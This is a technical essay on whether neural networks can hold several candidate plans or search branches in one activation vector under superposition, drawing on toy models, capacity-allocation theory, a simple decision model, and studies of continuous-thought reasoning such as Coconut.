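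A transformer can avoid much of this by storing its lines at different token positions. It applies the same feedforward weights to each position's vector separately, so it can evaluate lines stored on three squares without needing three sets of parameters. The lines interfere only when attention mixes information from their positions. This works as long as evaluating each line takes little information from other squares, which may not be true in chess.

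*MIMONets* (2023) describes a method for processing several inputs within one vector. The method multiplies each input by its own key, adds the results, runs the sum through a single network and uses matching keys to separate the answers. The same network can also take one input twice, under two keys. The two answers contain partly independent errors, so combining them improves accuracy, but the network then processes fewer distinct inputs. A planner that worked this way could judge two plans roughly or one plan more accurately with the same computation.

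### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025) in which a network with 50 hidden neurons learned to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues concluded that the trained network computed more functions than it had neurons.

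Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network adds its input to its output through a fixed random embedding whose directions overlap, which mixes the features. In effect, the network had to reproduce a linear mixture of its inputs as well as the ReLUs. The advantage grew with the strength of the mixture over part of the range and disappeared when they removed the mixture. Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs and that the full mechanism is still unresolved.

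The dispute then turned to the training loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, trained a similar network without the mixture. When trained on squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it shared its neurons among all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network used a shared code, although its outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct strength.

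So computation in superposition can arise in training, but a network with too few neurons may drop some functions instead. For a planner, that could mean considering fewer lines or evaluating each more crudely. Results from other small models are mixed. *Computation in Superposition* compares a handcrafted and a trained network on recognising valid pairs of first and last names, and finds that the trained one uses the handcrafted mechanism only in part. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) finds that networks trained on the all-pairs AND task learn dense circuits, whereas most theoretical constructions rely on sparse connections.

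Shared neurons don't show that a network had too few. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports that neurons can come to serve several features during training even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. A successful probe for a conjunction can also be misleading. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs even when the network's weights are random, provided the network is wide enough. A researcher who can read "line A has reached this position and the rook move is legal" from a layer therefore still has to show, by changing the activations, that later layers use it.

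There is little evidence that large networks come close to the theoretical limit. *Rotations in Superposition* mentions very early results from GPT-2 Small, in which a layer rarely seemed to have more independent pieces of computation than it had neurons. The compressed-computation experiments can't show how well superposition would work for a multi-step search, because their networks have only one layer of neurons and the largest errors that Linsefors and Bushnaq's theory predicts begin in the second layer.

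## Would training favour one line, a few or many?

Each extra line in a vector adds noise that makes the other lines harder to read, but it also gives the network another chance to find a good move. The narrowing claim depends on which effect is larger. If noise were the only drawback of extra lines, the best number would be smaller than the number that fits, but still more than one.

### A small decision model

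This model is an illustration, not a published result, and nobody has fitted it to a trained network. A network holds $K$ candidate lines, whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It reads each value with noise of variance $aK$, because the variance of interference grows in proportion to the number of active features. It then picks the line with the highest reading.

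Without noise, the network would gain $e(K)$, the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values. With noise, each reading has variance $1+aK$, so the highest is on average $e(K)\sqrt{1+aK}$. But only a fraction $1/(1+aK)$ of that height reflects the line's true value, and the rest is lucky noise. The expected gain over picking a line at random is therefore

$$\frac{e(K)}{\sqrt{1+aK}} .$$

*What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) applies similar reasoning to propositions ranked by noisy estimates, and shows that the true value of the top-ranked ones rises as the noise falls.

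The parameter $a$ is the variance of the noise that one line adds, divided by the variance of the lines' stored values. At a width of 768, a line with five active moves adds noise of variance 5/768, or 0.0065. If the stored values have a standard deviation of 0.25, $a$ is about 0.1. If their standard deviation is only 0.08, $a$ is about 1. Two lines then typically differ by 0.09, close to the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 in the earlier example of a wrong ranking.

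| Lines held, $K$ | $e(K)$ | Gain at $a=0.1$ | Gain at $a=1$ | Gain for very large $a$, times $\sqrt a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

At $a=0.1$ the best number of lines is 13, though 16 is almost as good. At $a=1$ it is 6, and anything from 4 to 8 comes within 4% of the best gain. As $a$ grows further, the best number falls to 5 and stays there. A single line gains nothing, since the network has nothing to compare it with. Interference alone therefore favours something like a beam search.

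A model of decision-making gives the same number. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), an agent divides a fixed amount of sampling time among any number of options. Splitting the time among $K$ options makes the noise variance of each estimate proportional to $K$, just as interference does here. When time is short, the agent does best by sampling exactly five options, whatever the distribution of their values. With more time, the best number grows, but more slowly than the time available. The same happens in the model above, where reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the best number only from 6 to about 50.

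People also quickly narrow their choices to around two to five options, according to studies that *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* cites. This may be because considering more options takes mental effort, or because people have plenty of capacity and use it to examine a few options well. Likewise, a network that holds five lines may have room for many more.

The figure of five lines depends on the noise adding up randomly. If all the lines interfere with a reading in the same direction, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to $K$ instead of $\sqrt K$. For very strong noise, the gain is then proportional to $e(K)/K$, which is 0.282 for both two and three lines and 0.257 for four. A fixed penalty for each line has a similar effect. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) considers someone who pays to measure items before choosing one, and shows that,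 with normal values and errors, if measuring any items is worthwhile, measuring three is too. Even under these less favourable assumptions, the best number of lines is at least two.

The model treats lines as separate candidates, but a planner also has to decide how deep to look. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) studies an agent with a fixed number of samples to use on a large decision tree. In a rich environment, the best policy is to explore two branches at every node, whatever the number of samples, and exploring one or three is much worse. In a poor environment, two is also best when samples are plentiful, but when they are scarce the agent should spread them across the first level and look no further. So a shortage of resources doesn't always favour following one line deeply. The study limits samples, though, and doesn't require the agent to keep the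 whole tree in one vector.

### A good first guess

A chess player rarely begins with candidates that look equally good. Suppose the network has a *prior*, an estimate of each line's worth before it examines the lines, that puts the first line one standard deviation ahead of the second. Suppose also that it combines this prior optimally with the noisy readings. The table shows how much the network gains by holding the second line as well as the first.

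| Head start of the first line | No noise | $a=0.1$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| One standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Two standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

With a head start of one standard deviation, the second line is better about 24% of the time, but at $a=1$ the readings are usually too noisy to tell when. More lines don't help much. If all the others start level behind the favourite, the gain at $a=1$ is about 0.045 with three lines, 0.038 with four and 0.015 with eight. At $a=0.1$ the network should still hold about nine lines, compared with 13 without the head start.

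An ideal chooser never loses by looking at a second line, because it can ignore the readings and play the favourite. One line could still be strictly best if the network compares lines more crudely. If it picks the highest reading without allowing for noise, then at $a=1$ and a head start of one standard deviation, the second line makes its choice worse by 0.04 on average. One line could also be best if other features make better use of the space. A second line worth 0.04 may not be able to compete with many other features for that space, though one worth 0.33 can.

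Networks could therefore narrow their search because their first guesses have improved. Training improves those guesses while also arranging the features, so the effect of interference is hard to isolate.

The model leaves out several things that could change these numbers:

- Candidate lines in the same position often have similar values. If their values have a correlation of 0.9, $a=0.1$ has the same effect as $a=1$, and the best number falls from 13 to 6.
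- Lines can share moves, and later layers can correct some of the interference. Both make extra lines cheaper.
- A network can spread lines over many positions, so that they interfere less.
- Extending and judging a line takes neurons as well as space in the vector.
- Every reading in the model belongs to the right line, so it has no binding errors.

The numbers are therefore better for comparing different pressures than for predicting how many lines Leela holds.

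### How training divides the space

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyse how features compete for room. They treat the width as a budget of $d$ dimensions, which training divides among the features as the capacities $C_i$ defined earlier. The best allocation gives more capacity to whichever feature reduces the training loss $L$ most per unit, until

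$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda$$

for every feature that has only part of a dimension. The number $\lambda$ is the same for all of them and works like a price. A feature whose last bit of capacity is still worth more than $\lambda$ gets a full dimension. If even a feature's first bit is worth less than $\lambda$, the network ignores that feature.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how quickly the benefit falls off. With diminishing returns, it makes sense to give many features a part of a dimension each. With increasing returns, the best allocation is all or nothing. In their main example, the network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. If the features are independent and have a kurtosis $\kappa$ above 3, the best allocation is

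$$C_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3},$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1.

For example, a feature that is zero about 84% of the time and otherwise spread evenly between two opposite values has a kurtosis of 11. At this kurtosis, the formula gives a full dimension to features with importance $\lambda$ or more, half a dimension to those at $0.6\lambda$, and nothing to those at $0.2\lambda$ or below. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they trained small networks with quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations. Mildly sparse features got either a full dimension or none, while rarer ones shared dimensions.

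Suppose the features for a second line are just important enough to get full dimensions in a network with no useful prior. In the decision model at $a=1$, giving the first line a head start of one standard deviation cuts the second line's worth from 0.33 to 0.04, a fall of nearly 90%. If the importance of the second line's features fell in proportion and $\lambda$ stayed the same, the formula would give them no capacity. This is only an illustration, because a gain in choosing moves is not the same quantity as $v_i$. But it shows how a fall in the second line's worth could remove that line completely, even if the network's width stayed the same.

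The analysis also gives a reason why overlap causes more error between features that are active together. In the quadratic example, if the directions of features $i$ and $j$ overlap, the network's output contains a term in $x_i x_j$ that the correct answer doesn't have. This term is zero unless both features are active. Scherlis and colleagues call such terms hallucinated correlations. They also prove that whenever a network uses its full capacity, its features fall into separate groups at right angles to each other, like the pairs and pentagons in the toy networks. A planner could therefore keep two lines apart by putting them in different groups, if it has enough dimensions for both.

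Shi and colleagues point out that these results assume independent features and the quadratic model, but the moves in a line depend heavily on one another. The results also describe the best allocation, which training may not reach.

### Lines that exclude each other

How well features can share space depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store four features, grouped into two pairs, in two dimensions. The networks put the members of a pair in opposite directions if they never occurred together, and at right angles if they always did. With three pairs whose members always occurred together, the same space had no room for right angles, so the networks placed the members of each pair side by side. If space is tighter still, features that occur together can merge into one.

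If an agent follows only one line at a time, line A on some boards and line B on others, the features for A's moves and B's moves are never active together. Training then favours placing them in opposite directions, because this saves space and causes no errors. But if the agent later tries to hold both lines, their features cancel. In the extreme case, where A's third move is $+u$ and B's third move is $-u$, the two sum to zero, so holding both moves gives the same vector as holding neither.

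A habit of following one line can lead a network to arrange its features so that two lines interfere with each other, and that interference then reinforces the habit. Nobody seems to have tested for this in a planning network, but it follows from how the toy networks behave. If it does happen, a researcher who measured interference between lines in a trained network could wrongly conclude that the network was too narrow to hold more than one. The same width might hold several lines easily if training had arranged the features differently.

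The habit doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose the features for A and B must share one dimension, each is active with probability $p$, and both are active with probability $c$. Storing them in opposite directions gives an expected squared error of $2c$, while keeping one and dropping the other gives $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when $c$ is less than $p/2$. Even if an agent would benefit from holding both lines in 40% of the positions where it considers A, sharing would still give a lower average error, although the lines would cancel in those positions. Once the features are in place, moving them may be difficult. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving between geometries, and that training often stopped at one that wasn't the best.

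Cancellation damages comparisons less than it damages the moves themselves. If the network writes the value of line A along $+u$ and the value of line B along $-u$, the vector contains $(v_A - v_B)u$, and the sign of $v_A - v_B$ shows which line is better. This difference doesn't show whether both lines are good or both are bad, but the network can choose between them without that information. Three values written along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane also keep their order. So opposite directions can be a convenient way to compare two lines after the network has evaluated them, but not to hold the moves during the evaluation.

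### When features help each other

Overlap between features that occur together can even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000. When the compressed vector had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, each helps the network reconstruct the other.

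In this case interference adds to the signal. If a few underlying patterns explain how the features vary together, and the vector has at least that many dimensions, a linear network can reconstruct every feature exactly despite the overlaps. It needs smaller weights than a code that gives each feature its own clear direction and uses a ReLU to remove interference. Prieto and colleagues found that the clusters became weaker at 800 dimensions and reappeared when they added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

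In a planner, the moves within one line are the natural candidates for this saving. If a sacrifice is nearly always followed by the same capture, a network can store both with strongly overlapping directions. Whole lines that tend to come up together could share space too, but they would be harder to tell apart. Suppose the directions that store the values of lines A and B have an inner product of ½. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.5, the readings are 0.85 and 0.80. The order is still right, but the gap has halved, so other noise can more easily reverse the order. With an inner product of −½, the readings are 0.35 and 0.20, and the gap grows by half. Constructive interference therefore makes a familiar group of lines easier to recognise, but makes it harder to choose among them.

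In both kinds of experiment, the network has to reconstruct its features. A game-playing network mostly has to choose a good move, so its training might preserve the differences between lines but lose much of their detail.

### Taking lines in turn

A network can also avoid interference between lines by working on one at a time. It evaluates line A, keeps only its first move and value, and uses the freed space for line B. At the end it compares the stored values.

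By the decision model's rough estimate, taking lines in turn becomes more attractive as interference gets worse. Suppose a line takes five features while the network evaluates it and one afterwards, so that each finished line adds a fifth as much noise. At $a=1$, taking three lines in turn gives a gain of about 0.51, more than the 0.48 from holding six at once. At $a=0.1$, the network would need to take six lines in turn to do better than holding 13 at once, with a gain of about 1.12 compared with 1.10.

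Evaluating lines in turn takes more time. Each of Leela's layers also has its own weights, so if early layers evaluate A and later layers evaluate B, the network has to learn much of the same chess knowledge twice. A recurrent network avoids this by applying the same weights repeatedly, and it can evaluate more lines if it runs for longer. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also evaluate lines in turn, with the text as additional memory.

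A line held for later still takes up room in the network's state. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) in which small recurrent networks had to output each input after a fixed delay. With a two-dimensional state, the best networks kept five features when there was no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at a delay of two, and one at longer delays. The number fell because new inputs arrive while old ones are still waiting, so a network with a delay of two steps has to keep track of values of three different ages for every feature.

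The best networks also rotated their state at each step so that items aligned with the readout roughly when they were due. When inputs are rare and positive, an item that isn't due yet causes no error if it points away from the readout, because a ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. A planner might keep a waiting line from interfering with the current one the same way. But these were selected solutions to a recall task, and only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had this geometry.

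A network that considers several lines one at a time would look like a single-line planner to anyone who examined only one layer or one step. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether different lines appear at different times and whether the final choice depends on more than one of them.

### Telling a limit from a habit

A network might hold only one line because it lacks room to store a second, because it reads the second too noisily to benefit from it, or because it learned to follow one line for some other reason. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the network or its training.

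| Change | Too little room | Noisy comparisons | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width | About twice as many lines | Slightly more lines | No change |
| Train with more unrelated features active | Fewer lines | More lines if none is the favourite, fewer if one is | No change |
| Use positions with no clear favourite | More lines, up to a limit that rises with width | More lines | Little change |
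| Write an extra line into the activations | Missing moves and recombined lines | Wrong order when values are close | Extra line readable but unused, or both lines cancel |

In the decision model, doubling the width halves $a$. If $a$ starts at 1, the best number of lines rises only from 6 to 7. A small effect of width would therefore be evidence against a storage limit, but not against interference in general. The effect can be larger when there is a favourite. If the favourite has a head start of one standard deviation, doubling the width raises the worth of a second line from 0.04 to 0.08, which might be just enough for the network to keep it. Wider networks may also make better first guesses, which would reduce the number of lines again. A fair test should therefore compare positions in which the narrow and wide networks favour their first choice equally strongly.

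Unrelated load adds the same noise whether the network holds one line or ten, so the extra noise from another line matters relatively less. If $a=1$ and the load adds noise of variance 9, the best number of lines rises from 6 to 13, although the gain falls from 0.48 to 0.35. With a favourite one standard deviation ahead, however, the same load reduces the value of a second line from 0.04 to 0.001, so it is sensible to hold only one. If storage were the limit, the load would reduce the number of lines in both cases. These predictions apply to networks trained with the load. Adding it to a finished network would show how robust the readings are, but not how many lines training would have favoured.

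The strength of the prior can vary between positions, so it is easy to test. In chess, some positions have one obvious recapture and others have several plausible moves. A network that holds one line in the first kind of position and four in the second is adjusting the number of lines to how useful extra ones are. If the number never rises above four, however uncertain the position, and this limit is higher in wider networks, a shortage of space becomes a much better explanation.

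A network's errors can show whether it has too little room for binding or merely tends to follow one line. If it has too little room, it should mix moves from different lines more often as it holds more lines, and lines that share moves should be affected most. If it merely tends to follow one line, that line should contain no moves from the others, which should be absent. But if two lines cancel after a researcher writes both into the activations, the cause could be either a lack of space or a geometry that formed because training never required the network to hold both.

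To tell those two cases apart, a researcher could train the network further, at the same width, on a task that requires two complete lines, such as reporting the best line and the second-best one. The researcher would then check whether the network still represents the board as well as before. If it learns the task with no loss elsewhere, it already had enough room. If it can learn the task only by getting worse at something else, the second line takes up space that its other features were using.

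## Can one vector carry a whole search frontier?

A search that only has to establish whether a goal is reachable can store the set of places it has reached without the routes to them. Zhu and colleagues show that a transformer can hold such a set in a single vector and extend it one step at a time. Their result is the strongest case for broad parallel search inside a network, but it depends on directions that don't overlap.

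### Reasoning without choosing a word

When a model reasons in words, it has to pick one at every step, which commits it to a single continuation. It can avoid that choice by feeding its hidden vector back to itself as a continuous thought, because the vector can have components along several continuations.

In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced a training method for this called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). Each training problem comes with a written solution. At stage $i$, the model produces $i$ continuous thoughts and then has to predict step $i$ of the solution. The training loss doesn't score the thoughts, so they can take any form that helps the prediction. Once the stage number exceeds the length of the solution, the model has to give the final answer instead.

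In the reachability task, the prompt lists the graph's edges, then the two candidate destinations, and then the starting vertex. Each edge consists of a source, a target and an end-of-edge marker.

### One search step in two layers

The construction by Zhu and colleagues divides every activation vector into a content block, two "buffer" blocks for copied information, and a position block. At each edge's marker, attention heads in the first layer copy the edge's source into the first buffer and its target into the second.

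The second layer carries out the search step. It compares the current thought with the source stored at every edge marker. If the thought contains that source, it attends to the edge and adds the edge's target. A feedforward layer then reads the result along every vertex's direction, sets readings below a small cutoff to 0 and all others to 1, and writes the vertices back. Finally, the network rescales the vector to length one.

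Suppose the start has edges to A and B, A has an edge to C, and B has edges to C and D. Another edge leads from E to F, but the start can't reach either of them. After one step, the thought contains the start, A and B. The table shows how the next thought arises.

| Vertex | Weight in thought 1 | After attention | Weight in thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
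| C | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| E and F | 0 | close to 0 | 0 |

C gains twice as much as D because two edges lead to it. The feedforward layer removes this difference, along with the small amounts that attention picks up from irrelevant positions. The proof sets the cutoff for these small amounts at $1/(4n)$ for a graph of $n$ vertices. A dense graph would need a lower cutoff, because attention divides its weight among all the edges the search is following, but sharper attention can reduce the noise enough for the lower cutoff to work.

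The network answers by adding the two candidates to the final thought. The reachable candidate is already in that thought, so it counts twice and has the highest reading.

The theorem covers every directed graph up to a chosen size, with a single set of weights. $D$ continuous thoughts are enough to contain every reachable vertex, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the most steps needed to get from any vertex to another it can reach. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps on a graph with $n$ vertices. Zhu and colleagues don't prove that written reasoning needs that many, and they leave a lower bound to future work.

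To keep the token vectors perpendicular, the content block and both buffers each need a dimension for every token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would take about 150,000 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues remark that nearly perpendicular directions could share a smaller space, but they don't prove that the search would still work.

### What overlap would do to the search

In a thought that contains $N$ vertices, each vertex has a weight of $1/\sqrt N$, so with 100 vertices each weight is only 0.1. A weight that small is still easy to read as long as the vertices' directions are perpendicular.

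The following estimates go beyond the paper and assume random directions instead. Noise in the reading of an absent vertex then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 at a width of 768, however many vertices the thought contains. Adding vertices weakens only the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{d/N}$, as it was for sums without rescaling. A weight is almost six standard deviations above zero with 23 vertices, but fewer than three with 100.

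Answering the final question is easier than continuing the search. With 100 vertices in the thought, comparing only the two candidates would pick the wrong one about 2.5% of the time. To take another step, the network has to decide whether each vertex has been reached, and a cutoff of 0.05 would miss about 8% of the reached vertices and admit about 8% of the others. A missed vertex can return if an edge from another reached vertex leads to it, but a wrongly admitted vertex stays in the set and brings in everything reachable from it.

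Errors are most likely just after attention, before the feedforward layer has evened out the weights. In the example, D has a weight of 0.12 at that point, while the noise at a width of 768 would be about 0.04. A cutoff halfway between 0 and D's weight would miss D about one time in twelve. A new vertex's weight is inversely proportional to the number of edges the search is following, so the width would have to grow with the square of that number to keep expansion reliable. A network can avoid much of this problem by amplifying the targets before it adds them. Multiplying them by five would put D more than seven standard deviations above zero. Overlap therefore doesn't rule out the method, but the method would need a different balance of weights from the one in the proof.

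### What the trained models did

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch, with a width of 768 and eight attention heads. The graphs averaged about 23 vertices and 36 edges, and the solutions took three or four steps. With Coconut, the model was almost always right. With ordinary chain of thought, it solved about 75% of the problems, no better than without any reasoning steps. Random guessing would solve 50%. A twelve-layer model with chain of thought reached 83%.

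A model that writes out its chain of thought has to choose the right vertex at the first step, when the goal may still be several steps away. The training solutions contain only correct paths, so the model doesn't learn from them how to recover from a wrong choice. Continuous thoughts let the model postpone choosing a vertex.

These experiments barely test the vector's capacity. Three separate copies of 23 vertices, one for each block in the construction, would take only 69 of the 768 dimensions. The high accuracy is evidence that training can find a parallel search when the vector has many spare dimensions, but it doesn't show how many vertices would fit.

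To see how the model searched, Zhu and colleagues summed the attention each edge received across all heads in the second layer. Frontier edges are a subset of the edges that start from reached vertices, and edges on the optimal path are a subset of the frontier edges.

| Type of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unreached vertex | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
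| From any reached vertex | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| From the search frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the optimal path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model mostly ignores edges it can't use yet, as the construction predicts. Unlike the construction, it also favours the newest vertices over older ones, and the optimal path over other branches. These patterns are averages, and the individual values vary a lot. At step 4, the standard deviation is 0.95 for frontier edges and 1.35 for optimal ones.

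The thoughts themselves become even more uneven. Across three training runs, the average inner product with a thought at step 1 was 6.4 to 6.8 for optimal vertices and 5.1 to 5.4 for the whole frontier. At step 4, it was 9.0 to 9.6 for optimal vertices and 2.1 to 2.3 for the whole frontier. If a typical frontier had five vertices, one of them optimal, the other four would average nearly 5 at step 1 but less than 0.5 at step 4, when the optimal vertex would dominate the mixture.

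### Is this a soft beam?

The trained model appears to rank its candidates, as a beam search does, but it has no fixed number to keep and no sharp cutoff. A vertex with a low weight can still contribute to the next step. "Soft beam" is a fair description, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the network was short of space, which it wasn't at this size.

The uneven weights don't depend on training on an optimal path at each step. The original training solutions always follow one, but Zhu and colleagues also trained a variant in which the target at stage $i$ was a random vertex exactly $i$ steps from the start. This variant was also almost always right, and its thoughts favoured optimal vertices in much the same way. The preference may come from the final training stage, which rewards the correct answer in both versions and can reshape the earlier thoughts. Some of the concentration at step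 4 is also on the answer itself, since many solutions end there.

If the vertices' directions overlapped, the more strongly a network emphasised one branch, the harder the others would be to read, even though it never explicitly removed them. Suppose a thought contains 100 vertices and gives one of them a weight of 0.8. The other 99 can then have a weight of only 0.06 each, down from 0.1 with equal weights. At a width of 768, that is less than two standard deviations above zero, so many of them would be lost. Later tests cast doubt on whether trained models use their mixtures to search at all.

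### A frontier leaves out the routes

As with the corners of the street grid, storing vertices instead of routes saves a lot of room. For example, a graph could have a start vertex followed by four layers of three vertices, with edges from every vertex to all those in the next layer. It would have 81 complete routes to the last layer but only 13 vertices. The final thought contains those 13 vertices, each with a weight of 0.28, so the vector can support a search over 81 routes without having room for all of them. It doesn't need binding, because it doesn't store any moves that have to stay together.

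The network can still recover a route afterwards, as the walker on the grid could. Earlier thoughts stay in the context, and together they show how many steps each vertex is from the start, so the network could work backwards from the goal. Zhu and colleagues' task doesn't require this, since the answer is a single vertex.

Choosing a move in a game is harder. If the thought contains a winning position and a losing one, the player has to know which first move leads to which, so each endpoint needs at least a label for its first move. A chess player also has to know whether a move leads to a good position against every reply. A sum of reachable positions is only enough to tell whether some path leads to the goal, and it would include checkmates that happen only if the opponent cooperates. To exclude them, the network would have to compare the replies at each of the opponent's turns and carry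 the results back to the first move.

The result therefore shows that some searches don't require one vector to hold many candidate plans, but it doesn't show that one vector can. The capacity claim, that each additional candidate plan activates more features, fails for searches in which many routes pass through the same states and the route doesn't affect the answer.

### Why one correct path can teach a broad search

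Coconut's training solutions contain one path each, so it is not obvious why the thoughts should include other branches. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse this with a simplified model. They again assume perpendicular token vectors, take the copying in the first layer as already learned, and use linear attention, which adds up the targets without averaging them. If a vertex $v$ has weight $\lambda_v$ in one thought, its weight in the next is

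$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u ,$$

where the sum runs over reached vertices with an edge to $v$, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the thought attends to edges whose source it contains. For any positive $\mu$, the next thought contains every vertex reachable within one more step and no others. The weights are uneven, though, because a vertex with more incoming edges gets more.

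This unevenness can limit $\mu$ during training. The model exponentiates weights to get probabilities, so if a thought contains four equally weighted vertices, a new vertex that two of them lead to is $e^{\mu/2}$ times as likely as one that only one leads to. That ratio is 2.7 at $\mu = 2$ and 148 at $\mu = 10$. If the correct vertex has only one incoming edge, a large $\mu$ would put most of the probability on vertices with more. Training therefore adjusts $\mu$ until the vertices the model predicts have, on average, as many incoming edges from reached vertices as the correct vertex does.

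Zhu and colleagues prove that $\mu$ settles at a finite value if the correct vertex has fewer such edges than the most connected vertex, and grows without limit otherwise. It also grows without limit under a loss that rewards the model for predicting any vertex reachable by the next step. They argue that a moderate $\mu$ lets the model follow the graph's edges without committing too early to the most connected branch.

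The training runs match the predicted growth. The stand-in for $\mu$ was the difference in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges. With ordinary Coconut, this difference levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data. With a loss that rewarded every frontier vertex, it was still rising after 150. The attention pattern also carried over to a third and fourth thought, even though the model had trained with no more than two.

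But a bounded $\mu$ doesn't seem necessary for a good search. The model whose $\mu$ was still rising answered 99.0% of test problems correctly, compared with 96.2% for ordinary Coconut. The simplification may explain this, because real transformers use softmax attention, where a very large $\mu$ can spread attention evenly over all usable edges if the vertices in the thought have equal weights. The original two-layer construction relies on this behavior.

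The same paper compares three widths, but the results don't establish a capacity limit. Accuracy was 62.0% at a width of 384, 98.8% at 768 and 97.7% at 1,536. However, 384 dimensions are far more than a model needs to represent 23 vertices, and changing the learning rate caused similar failures at a width of 768. Halving it reduced accuracy to 62.1%, and doubling it reduced accuracy to 58.1%. With the lower rate, training the first stage for twice as long brought accuracy back to 97.0%. The narrow model might also have recovered with different settings, but the paper reports only one result for it.

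### Fewer steps in exchange for width

Problems other than graph search can also benefit from working on many parts at once. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a network of small computations, some of which need the results of others. Written reasoning can do these one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the total number of computations. Latent reasoning, which includes continuous thoughts, can do every computation that is ready in the same step, so the number of steps grows only with the longest chain of dependencies. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds.

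The latent model needs enough width to hold all those intermediate results. For circuits made of simple logic gates, Xu and Sato's construction uses a width that grows with the size of the whole circuit, while a width that grows only with the logarithm of the input length is enough for written reasoning. They compare width to the number of processors in a parallel computer. Both widths are sufficient, but a narrower latent model might exist. As with graph search, though, the speedup in the proof relies on a vector that grows with the problem.

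Under a standard assumption about circuits, Xu and Sato also prove that latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning can't solve in the same number of steps, when that number grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. Written reasoning has a different advantage, which is that the model can choose words at random, while the latent model's hidden steps are deterministic. For example, it can estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by testing random assignments. Under another standard assumption, this makes written reasoning more powerful for some approximate counting and sampling problems. A planner could sample many plans one after another in the same way, without holding two at once.

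In Xu and Sato's experiments, latent reasoning needed fewer steps than written reasoning. On graph connectivity problems of size 32, latent reasoning reached 95.8% accuracy with four steps and 99.0% with six, while written reasoning reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. They used looped transformers because these were easier to train than Coconut. A looped transformer feeds the vectors at all its positions back into itself on every pass, so it can spread the search over the whole input instead of fitting it into one vector.

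## Does width or training decide how many alternatives survive?

Zhu and colleagues trained their two-layer model to search without first training it on ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether pretrained language models can also hold several candidates in one vector. They compared pretrained models that received mixtures with no further training, pretrained models fine-tuned to produce continuous thoughts, and small models trained on continuous thoughts from scratch. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once, and their accuracy depended on width. The results seem to support both limited width and training as explanations for narrowing.

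### Mixed words in pretrained models

Soft Thinking gives a model mixtures without retraining it. The model averages the vectors of its most likely next words, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the average as its next input instead of choosing one word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120.

To follow a mixture through the network, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to the activations of an earlier layer. They measured the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is zero when one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Across the layers, entropy was almost the same for mixtures as for ordinary words, and it was close to zero for both at the last layer. If the model kept several candidates open, entropy should have been higher for mixtures.

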